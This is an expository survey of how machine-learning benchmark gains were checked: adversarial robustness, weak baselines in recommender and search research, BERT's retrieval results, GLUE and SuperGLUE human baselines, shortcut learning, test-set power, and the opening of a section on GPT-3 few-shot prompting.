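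A tiny change to an image can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by training on images altered to cause mistakes. In 2019, a new version called TRADES had a reported error rate of 43.4% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over the standard 2017 method. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the 2017 method got worse if training went on too long. In one run, its error rate fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end. When they stopped early and used the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper, the 2017 method reached 42.3%, slightly better than TRADES. They had picked the stopping point by the test score, but in another experiment a separate validation set gave almost the same result (46.9% instead of 46.7%). TRADES had also relied on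 early stopping, and its error rate rose to 50.6% when training continued to the end. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all recent improvements in the training method. Extra data was an exception, lowering the error rate from 46.7% to 40.2% when combined with early stopping.

An outside test soon supported the result. In April 2020, Rice and colleagues reported that their early-stopped model ranked fifth among all defences on CIFAR-10, and first among those without extra data, under a separate set of attacks called AutoAttack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, then found that other basic settings also mattered. A slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, could lower accuracy on attacked images by more than 7%, probably enough to cancel the benefit of a new method. They reran earlier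 defences with better common settings and set new records.

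## Recommendation and search retested

Recommenders and search engines both produce ranked lists, and researchers in both fields had been comparing new neural networks with poorly tuned older methods. In retests published in 2019, most of the reported gains disappeared. In search, a new kind of model then beat even the tuned older methods by a wide margin, and a leading critic withdrew his criticism. The recommendation retests found only one method that came close to that improvement.

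### How recommendation methods work

A recommender usually starts from a table of which users bought, watched or saved which items. It then ranks the items that a user has not tried yet. Researchers call this collaborative filtering because it uses many people's choices to predict one person's.

Nearest-neighbour methods, which date from the 1990s, recommend items similar to the ones a user already has. They treat two items as similar if the same people use both. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, measured the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

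$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\| + h},$$

where $r_i$ has a 1 for every user of item $i$ and a 0 for everyone else. The numerator counts the shared users, and the denominator corrects for popularity. Suppose that 100 people watched one film, 64 watched another and 40 watched both. With $h = 0$, the similarity is $40/(10 \times 8) = 0.5$. Two obscure films that share their only viewer would score 1, although one viewer is hardly any evidence. Setting $h$ to 20 lowers the first score to 0.4 and the second to 0.05. A nearest-neighbour method can therefore do badly simply because nobody tuned $h$.

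Matrix factorisation became standard after the Netflix Prize, a film recommendation contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. It gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, and predicts the user's interest as

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i.$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the table. If one position in the films' lists comes to reflect how much action a film contains, the same position in a user's list reflects how much that user likes action. SLIM, a linear method, works without these lists and scores an item by adding up learned weights for the other items the user has.

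### Most neural recommenders lost to older methods

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for ranking items. To count as reproducible, a paper needed working code and at least one available dataset, with enough detail to recreate the original split into training and test data. Only seven qualified.

"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (2019) reran seven neural recommenders, each on its original data with its published hyperparameters, and tried 35 settings for each of the simple methods it compared them with. Six of the seven often lost to nearest neighbours or similarly simple methods. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat all of those methods but did not consistently beat a tuned SLIM, which is a linear model.

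*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021) extended the study to two more conferences and a wider range of older methods. It covered 26 papers, of which 12 were reproducible. Nearest neighbours and other simple methods outperformed eight of the 12 networks, and adding matrix factorisation and linear models to the comparison raised that number to 11. The exception was again Mult-VAE, which had a clear advantage on only one dataset.

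Several of the 11 networks counted as losing still won on one dataset out of two or four, and the best older method varied from one dataset to the next. The results for NeuMF, an influential network from 2017, show how close some of the contests were. NeuMF replaces the simple product in matrix factorisation with a neural network, which in principle can learn more complicated relationships between users and items. The table gives its hit rate, which is how often an item hidden from the method appeared among its top ten recommendations.

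| Method | MovieLens 1M (films) | Pinterest (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 45.3% | 27.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, by item | 66.0% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, by user | 67.1% | 86.1% |
| NeuMF | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| SLIM | 71.6% | – |

On MovieLens, NeuMF was clearly better than nearest neighbours, and SLIM's lead over NeuMF was too small to mean much. NeuMF was arguably about as good as the best older method on both datasets. But its original paper presented it as an advance, and on MovieLens it took four hours to train with a graphics chip, while SLIM took four minutes without one.

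According to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, Rendle and others later confirmed that NeuMF could not consistently beat simple methods, and found that a neural network has trouble learning even the plain product it was supposed to improve on. That difficulty may explain why the more flexible design didn't help.

### Where the apparent gains came from

The most common fault was poor tuning of the older methods. The NeuMF paper tuned only the number of neighbours in its nearest-neighbour baseline. The paper on CMN, another network, used a nearest-neighbour baseline without the correction $h$. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, because researchers have a strong incentive to keep improving a new method until it beats the older ones and little incentive to improve the older ones.

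Later papers then reused weak baselines. CVAE, a network from 2017 that recommends scientific articles, improved on an earlier network called CDL. With lists of 50 recommendations on one dataset, CVAE found 7.7% of the articles that users had saved and CDL found 5.4%. In the same tests, a nearest-neighbour method that also used the articles' content found 18% to 19%. A researcher who compared only the two networks would see progress. NeuMF had a similar effect on a larger scale, since papers on most of the later networks in the study used it as a baseline.

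Some papers also had faults in their test data or scoring. Several research teams had used the test set to decide when to stop training. SpectralCF, a 2018 network, beat every simple method by a wide margin on the MovieLens split that its inventors had published, but popular items were far more dominant in that test set than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the original paper described, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations contained 18.4% of the hidden items, compared with 18.5% for recommending the most popular films to everyone. They asked the inventors about the published split and received no explanation.

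Other replies were more helpful. One team shared its unpublished code on request. The inventors of another network, NeuRec, tried to help reproduce their results, but nobody could work out why the new figures differed from the published ones. For the 14 papers that the extended study could not reproduce, ten requests went unanswered.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call much of the reported improvement "phantom progress" and attribute it partly to researchers' freedom in choosing how to test their methods. The 12 reproducible papers used 18 datasets, many ways of dividing them and lists of one to 300 recommendations, mostly without explaining these choices. With so many combinations, a new method is likely to beat older ones on at least one. Neural networks were also fashionable, so a paper without one might have been harder to publish. Fair comparisons could also take a lot of computing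 time. One network needed almost five days to train on MovieLens, while a matrix factorisation method that beat it on every measure needed four minutes.

The retests support the claim that neural networks had brought little to this task by 2018. They are weaker evidence about papers without usable code, which were more than half of the sample, and about other tasks such as predicting a visitor's next click. Recommendation methods were still improving, however. EASE^R, a linear model published in 2019, was more accurate than NeuMF on MovieLens and trained in about 12 seconds. Most researchers were neglecting simple methods of this kind.

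### How researchers score a search engine

In the standard search task, ad hoc retrieval, a system ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. TREC, a yearly evaluation organised by the US standards agency NIST, supplies many of the collections, along with human judgements of which documents are relevant.

Older studies usually report average precision, which is like the MAP@R score for image retrieval but does not stop after the first $R$ results. At each relevant result, researchers calculate the share of results so far that are relevant, then divide the sum of these shares by the number of relevant documents in the collection. If a query has three relevant documents and the system puts them in positions 1, 3 and 6, average precision is $(1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3$, or 0.72. Researchers then average the scores over all queries.

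The classic ranking method, BM25, looks for the query's words in each document. A word counts for more if it is rare in the collection or appears often in the document, and long documents get no unfair advantage. RM3, a common addition, runs the search once, picks out characteristic words from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. This lets it find relevant documents that use different words from the original query. Both methods have settings that need tuning.

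### Ten years of improvements that did not add up

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected results from search experiments published at two major conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but the researchers found little sign that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system originally entered in TREC.

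Their shorter workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives some of the figures. The 108 papers in the survey used 83 test collections, many of them assembled from parts of others, so few results were directly comparable. Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection from the 1990s, better than all but four of the results published since its release. The exception was a web task from 2003, on which scores kept rising.

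How could so many improvements lead nowhere? Each paper added a new technique to a baseline and reported a gain. The gains would accumulate only if they were additive, meaning that a technique that helps a weak system also helps a strong one. If $s(b)$ is the score of a system $b$ and $s(b + t)$ its score with technique $t$ added, the gain is

$$\Delta_t(b) = s(b + t) - s(b).$$

A technique is fully additive if $\Delta_t$ is as large for a strong system as for a weak one. Two techniques that help in the same way are usually not fully additive. For example, a new way of adding related words to a query may greatly improve plain BM25 but not help a system that already uses RM3.

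Armstrong and colleagues found that the gains from common techniques added up on average, but not always. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) added newer techniques to 101 existing systems and got much worse results than Armstrong's group had. One technique, which reorders results to cover a query's different possible meanings, significantly improved 18 of 19 weak systems, 25 of 42 medium ones and one of ten strong ones. Some other techniques made most of the strong systems worse. The strong systems still had room to improve, since an ideal ordering of the same documents scored 24% higher on average than the reordered results.

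Kharazmi and colleagues also warn against reading the earlier survey as proof that search had stopped improving. The survey's best-known chart compares many results from short queries with a record that usually came from longer, more detailed ones. When they compared only results from short queries, published results had beaten the original TREC record more than once on every collection, and most had beaten it on two collections. Search had made some progress, but weak baselines made it hard to tell which papers had contributed.

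### Neural rankers on a strong baseline

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, complained that the same thing was happening with neural networks. He tuned an old method, BM25 with RM3, on the data used in two new papers, which he left unnamed. It scored 0.297, the same as the best network in the first paper, and 0.299 against 0.272 in the second. Lin noted that two examples could not show how common the problem was. He also limited his complaint to networks trained without the logs of queries and clicks that only large companies have.

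A more systematic follow-up, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, including Lin, 2019), collected 109 papers that reported average precision on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles with 249 judged queries. Only six of the papers beat 0.333, the best score in the original 2004 evaluation. In 65 papers, even the best result was below that of untuned RM3. The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper on merging the rankings of several systems, which made it hard for any single system to beat, but scores over the whole period also showed no obvious upward trend.

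Yang and colleagues then tested additivity directly. They ran BM25 with RM3, carefully tuned, and used each of five neural networks to rerank the results. The final score of a document was a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{score}_{\text{network}} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{score}_{\text{RM3}}.$$

They chose the weight $\alpha$ on separate validation queries, so a useless network could get a weight near zero.

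| Network added | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3033 | – |
| DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
| CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
| KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM's gain was statistically significant, and it remained so after a correction for testing several networks. DRMM's inventors had reported an increase over plain BM25 from 0.255 to 0.279, so about half of the gain remained over the stronger baseline. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues used a different implementation of DRMM.

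The experiment covered five networks in one software package, trained on only a few hundred queries. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lack of training data may have been the problem. DRMM mostly matches words, while three of the others are designed to match meanings, and a few hundred queries may be too few to learn meanings from. The experiment therefore did not settle whether the networks were bad at search or merely short of training data.

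### The jump in 2019

The answer was BERT, a different kind of network that Google released in October 2018. The language model had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, and it soon set records on language tests too. To use it for search, researchers had BM25 pick candidates, then sorted them by BERT's estimate of how well each one answered the query.

Nogueira and Cho first reported results for this method in January 2019, on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real Bing queries and short passages from web pages. Each query scores $1/k$, where $k$ is the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. The leaderboard ranks systems by the average of these scores, called MRR@10. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports that BM25 scored 0.165 on the test set and that the best system at the start of January scored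 0.281. Less than a week later, BERT reached 0.359. At least two other teams confirmed its effectiveness within weeks.

Results on a public leaderboard can be doubted because groups can make repeated attempts. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes a more rigorous test. Fifteen groups submitted 75 rankings, some of whole documents and some of passages. Nobody could tune to the test answers, because NIST's assessors judged the results only after every group had submitted. The organisers also encouraged people to enter strong traditional methods, including tuned versions of BM25 and RM3.

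The assessors graded each result from 0 to 3, and the main score used the top ten:

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the grade of the $i$-th result, and $Z$ is the sum for a perfect ranking. A top-graded document adds 3 to the sum if it is ranked first, but only about 0.9 if it is ranked tenth.

| Type of system | Best score, documents | Lead over best traditional, documents | Lead over best traditional, passages |
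|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 0.561 | – | – |
| Neural, without a large pretrained language model | 0.644 | 15% | 24% |
| BERT and similar models | 0.726 | 29% | 37% |

In document search, the best BERT system beat the best traditional one on 36 of 43 queries. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. That figure is somewhat too low because the best system of each type was picked after the results were known, but not by enough to matter.

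At least two BERT systems scored below the best traditional one. The size of the winning BERT system's lead also depends on the measure. Its average precision over the top 100 documents was 0.314, 11% higher than the 0.282 of one of the tuned BM25 baselines. Both systems found about the same amount of relevant material in their top 100, so BERT's main advantage was in putting the best documents first. Most people want that from a search engine, but a lawyer who needs every relevant document would gain less.

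### Lin's recantation

Lin withdrew his complaint in the December 2019 issue of SIGIR Forum, the newsletter that had published it a year earlier. In *The neural hype, justified!*, he wrote that he wanted to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs" and marvelled at how much had changed in a year. Keyaki (欅, 2022) reports in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク*, a summary for Japanese readers, that Lin accepted that BERT and related models had substantially improved search, and thanked Google for releasing the code and the trained models.

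Lin's criticism of the older networks still stood. In 2020, Yates and others retested a larger set of them with entirely different software and, according to Lin, Nogueira and Yates, again found that most could not beat a well-tuned keyword search on limited data. Lin had changed his mind about neural search because the models had changed. By 2020, his 2018 article was a year out of date as evidence that search had stalled.

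### Why this gain survived

The TREC result met the conditions that most earlier claims had not. The traditional methods were tuned, all methods were tested on the same queries, nobody could see the answers, and several independent teams got good results with BERT. BERT's lead was also far larger than the differences that tuning BM25 and RM3 had produced.

Craswell and colleagues are more cautious about the cause. Their track supplied 367,000 training queries for documents and 503,000 for passages, compared with the 249 queries of Robust04. Neural systems without a large language model also beat the traditional methods, which suggests that the extra data helped a lot. The judging may have mattered too. Assessors check only some of the documents, largely those that participating systems rank highly, and scoring normally treats the rest as irrelevant. On an old collection, a new kind of system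 can therefore lose marks for finding good documents that nobody judged. In 2019, neural systems helped determine which documents the assessors saw. The organisers wanted more rounds of blind testing before drawing general conclusions from 43 queries.

Results on Robust04 help separate these explanations, because its judgements long predate BERT and it had few training queries. Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, scored an article's sentences one by one, since BERT could not read long documents, and combined the scores. This gave an average precision of 0.328, the highest they knew of for a neural method but still below the 2009 record. The gain over the tuned baseline was about twice DRMM's. HyperAI's leaderboard *Ad Hoc Information Retrieval On Trec Robust04* lists a score of 0.388 for monoT5-3B, a later ranker that also uses a pretrained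 language model. monoT5-3B beat the record without being trained on Robust04.

BERT's earlier training probably explains much of this. The older networks had to learn from search data which words and phrases mean similar things. BERT had already learned a lot about language from ordinary text, so it needed far fewer judged queries. *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (Dai and Callan, 2019) found that giving BERT additional search knowledge helped on related tasks with little training data. BM25 and RM3 also lacked BERT's knowledge of language, which would explain why the gain was additive.

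The improvement required much more computing time. In a comparison that Keyaki reproduces, BERT took 100 to 1,000 times as long as BM25 to answer a query, which is one reason to use BERT only to rerank a short list of candidates.

The recommendation networks had no comparable source of outside knowledge. Most learned only from a table of users and items, and ordinary text doesn't teach a model how a given user will respond to a given item. CDL and CVAE also used the text of the articles they recommended, but they had only two small datasets to learn from, and on most tests they did worse than a nearest-neighbour method that used the same text.

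## GLUE and SuperGLUE, passed soon after release

BERT set records on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine language tasks released in April 2018, before it improved search in 2019. By early July 2019, a later model had passed GLUE's human baseline, the score of ordinary people on the same tasks. GLUE's makers had by then built a harder successor, SuperGLUE, and models passed its human baseline around the start of 2021. Progress looks very fast over the whole period but stalled if only the last 15 months are considered.

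### Nine tasks and one score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reused existing English datasets that researchers already considered hard and interesting. Each item is a sentence or a pair of sentences. Four tasks test inference, which here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some tasks deliberately have few training examples, to favour models that already have some general knowledge of language. Developers gave the leading systems, including BERT, this general knowledge by pretraining them on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on each task's examples.

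The scores below come from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). The model is MT-DNN, a variant of BERT that led the ranking in May 2019. Nangia and Bowman nickname it BigBird.

| Task | What the model decides | Test items | People | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | about 1,000 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | whether a line from a film review is positive | 1,821 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
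| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 1,725 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | about 1,400 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP | whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same | 390,965 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 19,643 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 5,463 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
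| RTE | whether one text implies another | 3,000 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 147 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | | **87.1** | **83.9** |

Most of these scores are accuracies. CoLA and STS-B use correlations with the official answers, multiplied by 100. Where a task has two measures or two test sections, the table shows their average. The overall score gives every task the same weight:

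$$\text{GLUE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} s_{tj},$$

where $s_{tj}$ is the score on task $t$ by the $j$-th of its $m_t$ measures. WNLI therefore counts as much as QQP, which has more than 2,600 times as many test items. A single extra right answer on WNLI raises the overall score by 0.08 points.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) asked other researchers to suggest tasks for SuperGLUE and received about 30 suggestions. They tried the suitable ones on BERT and on people, then dropped tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without long training. Eight tasks remained. Two of them, RTE and a new version of the pronoun task, were the hardest tasks from GLUE. Others ask questions about whole paragraphs or test knowledge of cause and effect. For example, a model has to choose whether "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was caused by the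 sun rising or by somebody cutting the grass. The overall score is again an equally weighted average. People scored 89.8, and BERT with some extra training scored 71.5.

### Who the people were

Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers to set the human baseline on GLUE. For each task, the workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples. Anyone who got at least 65% right could continue, a low threshold meant only to ensure some effort. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items, or 145 for WNLI, and Nangia and Bowman scored the majority answer.

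Nangia and Bowman call the crowd workers' score a conservative estimate of human performance. On CoLA, for example, linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study, about five points more than the workers. The workers did worst against the models on QQP, where the models had 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write simple instructions that matched QQP's official answers, so a model may have won there by learning the labellers' habits. When BERT had only 500 training examples per task, its overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

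On items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than on the full sample. This comparison favours people somewhat, because they tend to agree on items they find easy. Even on these items, their answers often differed from the official ones, which suggests that the highest meaningful score on GLUE was well below 100.

The human baseline for SuperGLUE is no more reliable. Its makers took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and hired crowd workers for the rest. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), they used 100 random test items for each of the crowdsourced tasks, with five workers voting on each item. On one of these tasks, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, people scored 89.0. With 100 items, that score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, enough to move the eight-task average by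 0.4. Models first passed the baseline by margins of about that size.

### Two readings of the same scores

The table gives leading scores at several dates, although the 71.5 in May 2019 is only the SuperGLUE makers' own starting point.

| Date | System | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | best at GLUE's launch | 70.0 | – |
| 2018, before BERT | OpenAI's GPT | 72.8 | – |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | – |
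| May 2019 | MT-DNN (GLUE), BERT with extra training (SuperGLUE) | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | – |
| late July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 | – |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | 89.4 | – |
| 2019, before T5 | previous SuperGLUE record | – | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| | *People* | *87.1* | *89.8* |

The figures for GPT and BERT come from *BERT* (2018), and those for the next few records from the SuperGLUE paper, *RoBERTa* (2019) and *ALBERT* (2019). T5's scores come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and DeBERTa's from Microsoft. The launch score is uncertain by a few points, because the SuperGLUE paper lists only 66.5 for a model based on ELMo, an early pretrained network.

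How fast progress looks depends on the starting date. In the 15 months from October 2019, the best score rose by only 0.5 points on GLUE and 1.4 on SuperGLUE. GPT-3 came out during that time but did not set a SuperGLUE record. Starting from 2018, though, models took under 15 months to pass the human baseline on GLUE. On SuperGLUE, T5 closed 95% of the gap between BERT and people within six months of the test's release. The SuperGLUE paper had predicted that the gaps would be hard to close.

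The flat stretch is weak evidence of stagnation, since both scores were already near or above the human level and the official answers limited how much higher they could go. The scores also don't measure efficiency, which improved when DeBERTa beat T5 with 1.5 billion parameters to T5's 11 billion.

The rapid rise in GLUE scores also somewhat overstates progress. For about a year, no system had beaten the 65.1% on WNLI that comes from always giving the more common answer. Researchers then created more training examples and had the model compare the possible meanings of a pronoun instead of judging each one separately, which raised the best score to 90.4%. This gain, on a task with 147 test items, accounts for 2.8 of the 4.5 points by which the GLUE record rose between May and early July 2019. Without it, XLNet would have scored 85.6 on GLUE, below the human baseline. XLNet's 98.6% on QNLI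 also relied on ranking candidate answers against each other, which *RoBERTa* describes as a much simpler version of the task.

Some of the climb in scores was also wrongly credited to new designs. XLNet was a new design, while RoBERTa kept BERT's design and its main training exercise of filling in hidden words. RoBERTa's developers trained it for longer, on larger batches and about ten times as much text. On the development examples for MNLI, BERT scored 86.6%, XLNet 89.8% and RoBERTa 90.2%. RoBERTa already reached 89.0% with roughly the same amount of text as BERT. As with the retrained ResNets, an old design could match the new one when it was trained better.

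### Right answers from shortcuts

A model can score well without understanding what it reads. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI relied on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that a first sentence implies a second whenever the first contains all the words of the second. In the MNLI training examples where this shortcut applies, it gives the right answer 2,158 times and the wrong one 261 times. Because it is right in 89% of these examples, training does little to steer a model toward a better method.

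To find out, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each. They called the result HANS. In half of the pairs a shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. They then tested a version of BERT that scored 84% on MNLI itself:

| Shortcut: assume that the first sentence implies | A pair where this fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
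|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. When the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got none of the pairs right. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they weren't using the shortcuts. Three linguists averaged 97%.

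McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on every part of HANS rose to 100% after rounding, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI scores therefore barely distinguished a model that relied on the shortcuts from one that had learned to avoid them in these sentences.

The fix generalized only partly. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT handled some of the omitted templates but scored 0% on others. On another team's test of word overlap, BERT's accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

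HANS is good evidence that MNLI scores overstated what models understood, but it doesn't show that the gains were empty. BERT got 16% right on examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, while three older kinds of model got only 1% or 2%. So the model with the best MNLI score also relied on this shortcut least. McCoy and colleagues tested a smaller version of BERT, not the models that held the records in late 2019 and 2020. BERT's advantage also carried over to search, where assessors judged the results blind.

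GLUE included a separate set of handwritten diagnostic pairs. According to the SuperGLUE paper, models scored 0.42 on these in 2019, on a scale where guessing gives about 0, while people scored 0.80. The overall GLUE score, which excluded these pairs, had already passed the human baseline. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises researchers for treating GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress in language. When Microsoft announced DeBERTa's record, it wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

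### Test sets too small for the gains

Small test sets made some of the reported gains hard to confirm. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined the statistical power of language experiments, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Researchers usually want at least 80%. With McNemar's test, the smallest gain $\Delta$ that meets this standard is roughly

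$$\Delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test items and $d$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two models gets right.

Card and colleagues estimated $d$ from the answers of ten strong models, then calculated the smallest detectable gain over the best GLUE systems of May 2020. They compared this gain with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

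| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, same sources as the training data | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, other sources | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

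On MRPC, a new model would need about 28 more right answers than the old one for a reliable comparison, but papers typically claimed a lead of 11. Detecting a lead that small would take about 11,400 test items if the models disagreed at the same rate. Card and colleagues suggest enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them.

The problem affected only the three smallest of these test sets. On the others, the average claimed gain was large enough to detect. But many of the claimed gains were over weaker models than the record holder, and gains over the record were likely smaller. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimate that about half of the claimed improvements would have passed one. Small test sets also exaggerate the gains that pass, because a small real difference reaches significance only when luck makes it look bigger.

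These figures are for single tasks, and Card and colleagues did not work out the power of the overall score. A model that is slightly ahead on all nine tasks may have a convincing lead even if no single result is significant. But RoBERTa, which led XLNet by 0.1 points overall, was ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Two more right answers from XLNet on WNLI would have erased that lead.

### Harder tests or better ones

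By January 2021, Sam Bowman, who had helped create both benchmarks, saw no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. No successor was planned for the near term.

One proposal was to keep making the test harder. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write test items and try them on a current model, looking for ones it gets wrong. Developers can train better models on these items, and people then write new items to challenge those models, so the test doesn't become too easy as GLUE did.

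*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) agreed that evaluation was broken but objected to selecting test items that current models fail. Those models will score badly on such a test however capable they are, so a low score is weak evidence about the ability the test should measure. The paper called instead for better-designed tests with more items, more reliable answers and better handling of social bias.

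Their objection matters for measuring a plateau because each new round of Dynabench starts with low scores by design. Those scores are not evidence that models have stopped improving, and they are hard to compare with scores from other rounds because the items change. Larger and more reliable tests would have dealt with the problem that Card and colleagues found, but models can still score so high on a fixed test that it no longer measures improvement.

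Several groups used Dynabench, but it did not become the standard replacement for SuperGLUE. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a Stanford team that used it to collect difficult examples of positive and negative sentences, and a project by Facebook and the University of Maryland to collect quiz questions. Other groups used the site only to host a leaderboard and evaluate models. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE* reports that SuperGLUE scores levelled off at 91.2 to 91.3 in 2022 and that leading developers then stopped submitting models. Its list of replacements includes MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects), GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and HELM, but not Dynabench.

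Bowman and Dahl proposed standards rather than a particular test, so their influence is harder to trace. The 2026 relabelling of ImageNet, in which trained annotators checked every image, is the kind of work they asked for, though it came long after the top scores had stopped rising.

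## GPT-3 and the gains that standard tests missed

The language model GPT-3 came out in May 2020, when the records on GLUE and SuperGLUE were barely moving. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, 17 points below the record, so anyone who judged progress by the leaderboard had little reason to notice it. But with only 32 examples of each task and no further training, it scored higher than a BERT model trained on about 125,000 examples, which got 69.0. Readers disagreed about whether this was a breakthrough or a mediocre result from an enormous model.

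### Next-word prediction and few-shot prompting

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token in a text from the tokens before it. For each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The loss measures how badly it predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

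A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A program writes text by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Developers had fine-tuned BERT and its successors for each task on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so each task normally gets its own version of the model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning GPT-3. They put a few solved examples into the prompt, added an unsolved one and let the model continue the text. For translation, the prompt might contain ten English sentences with their French versions, then an eleventh English sentence. The parameters stay the same, so developers can use the same model for every task.

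The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with one example (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot). For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

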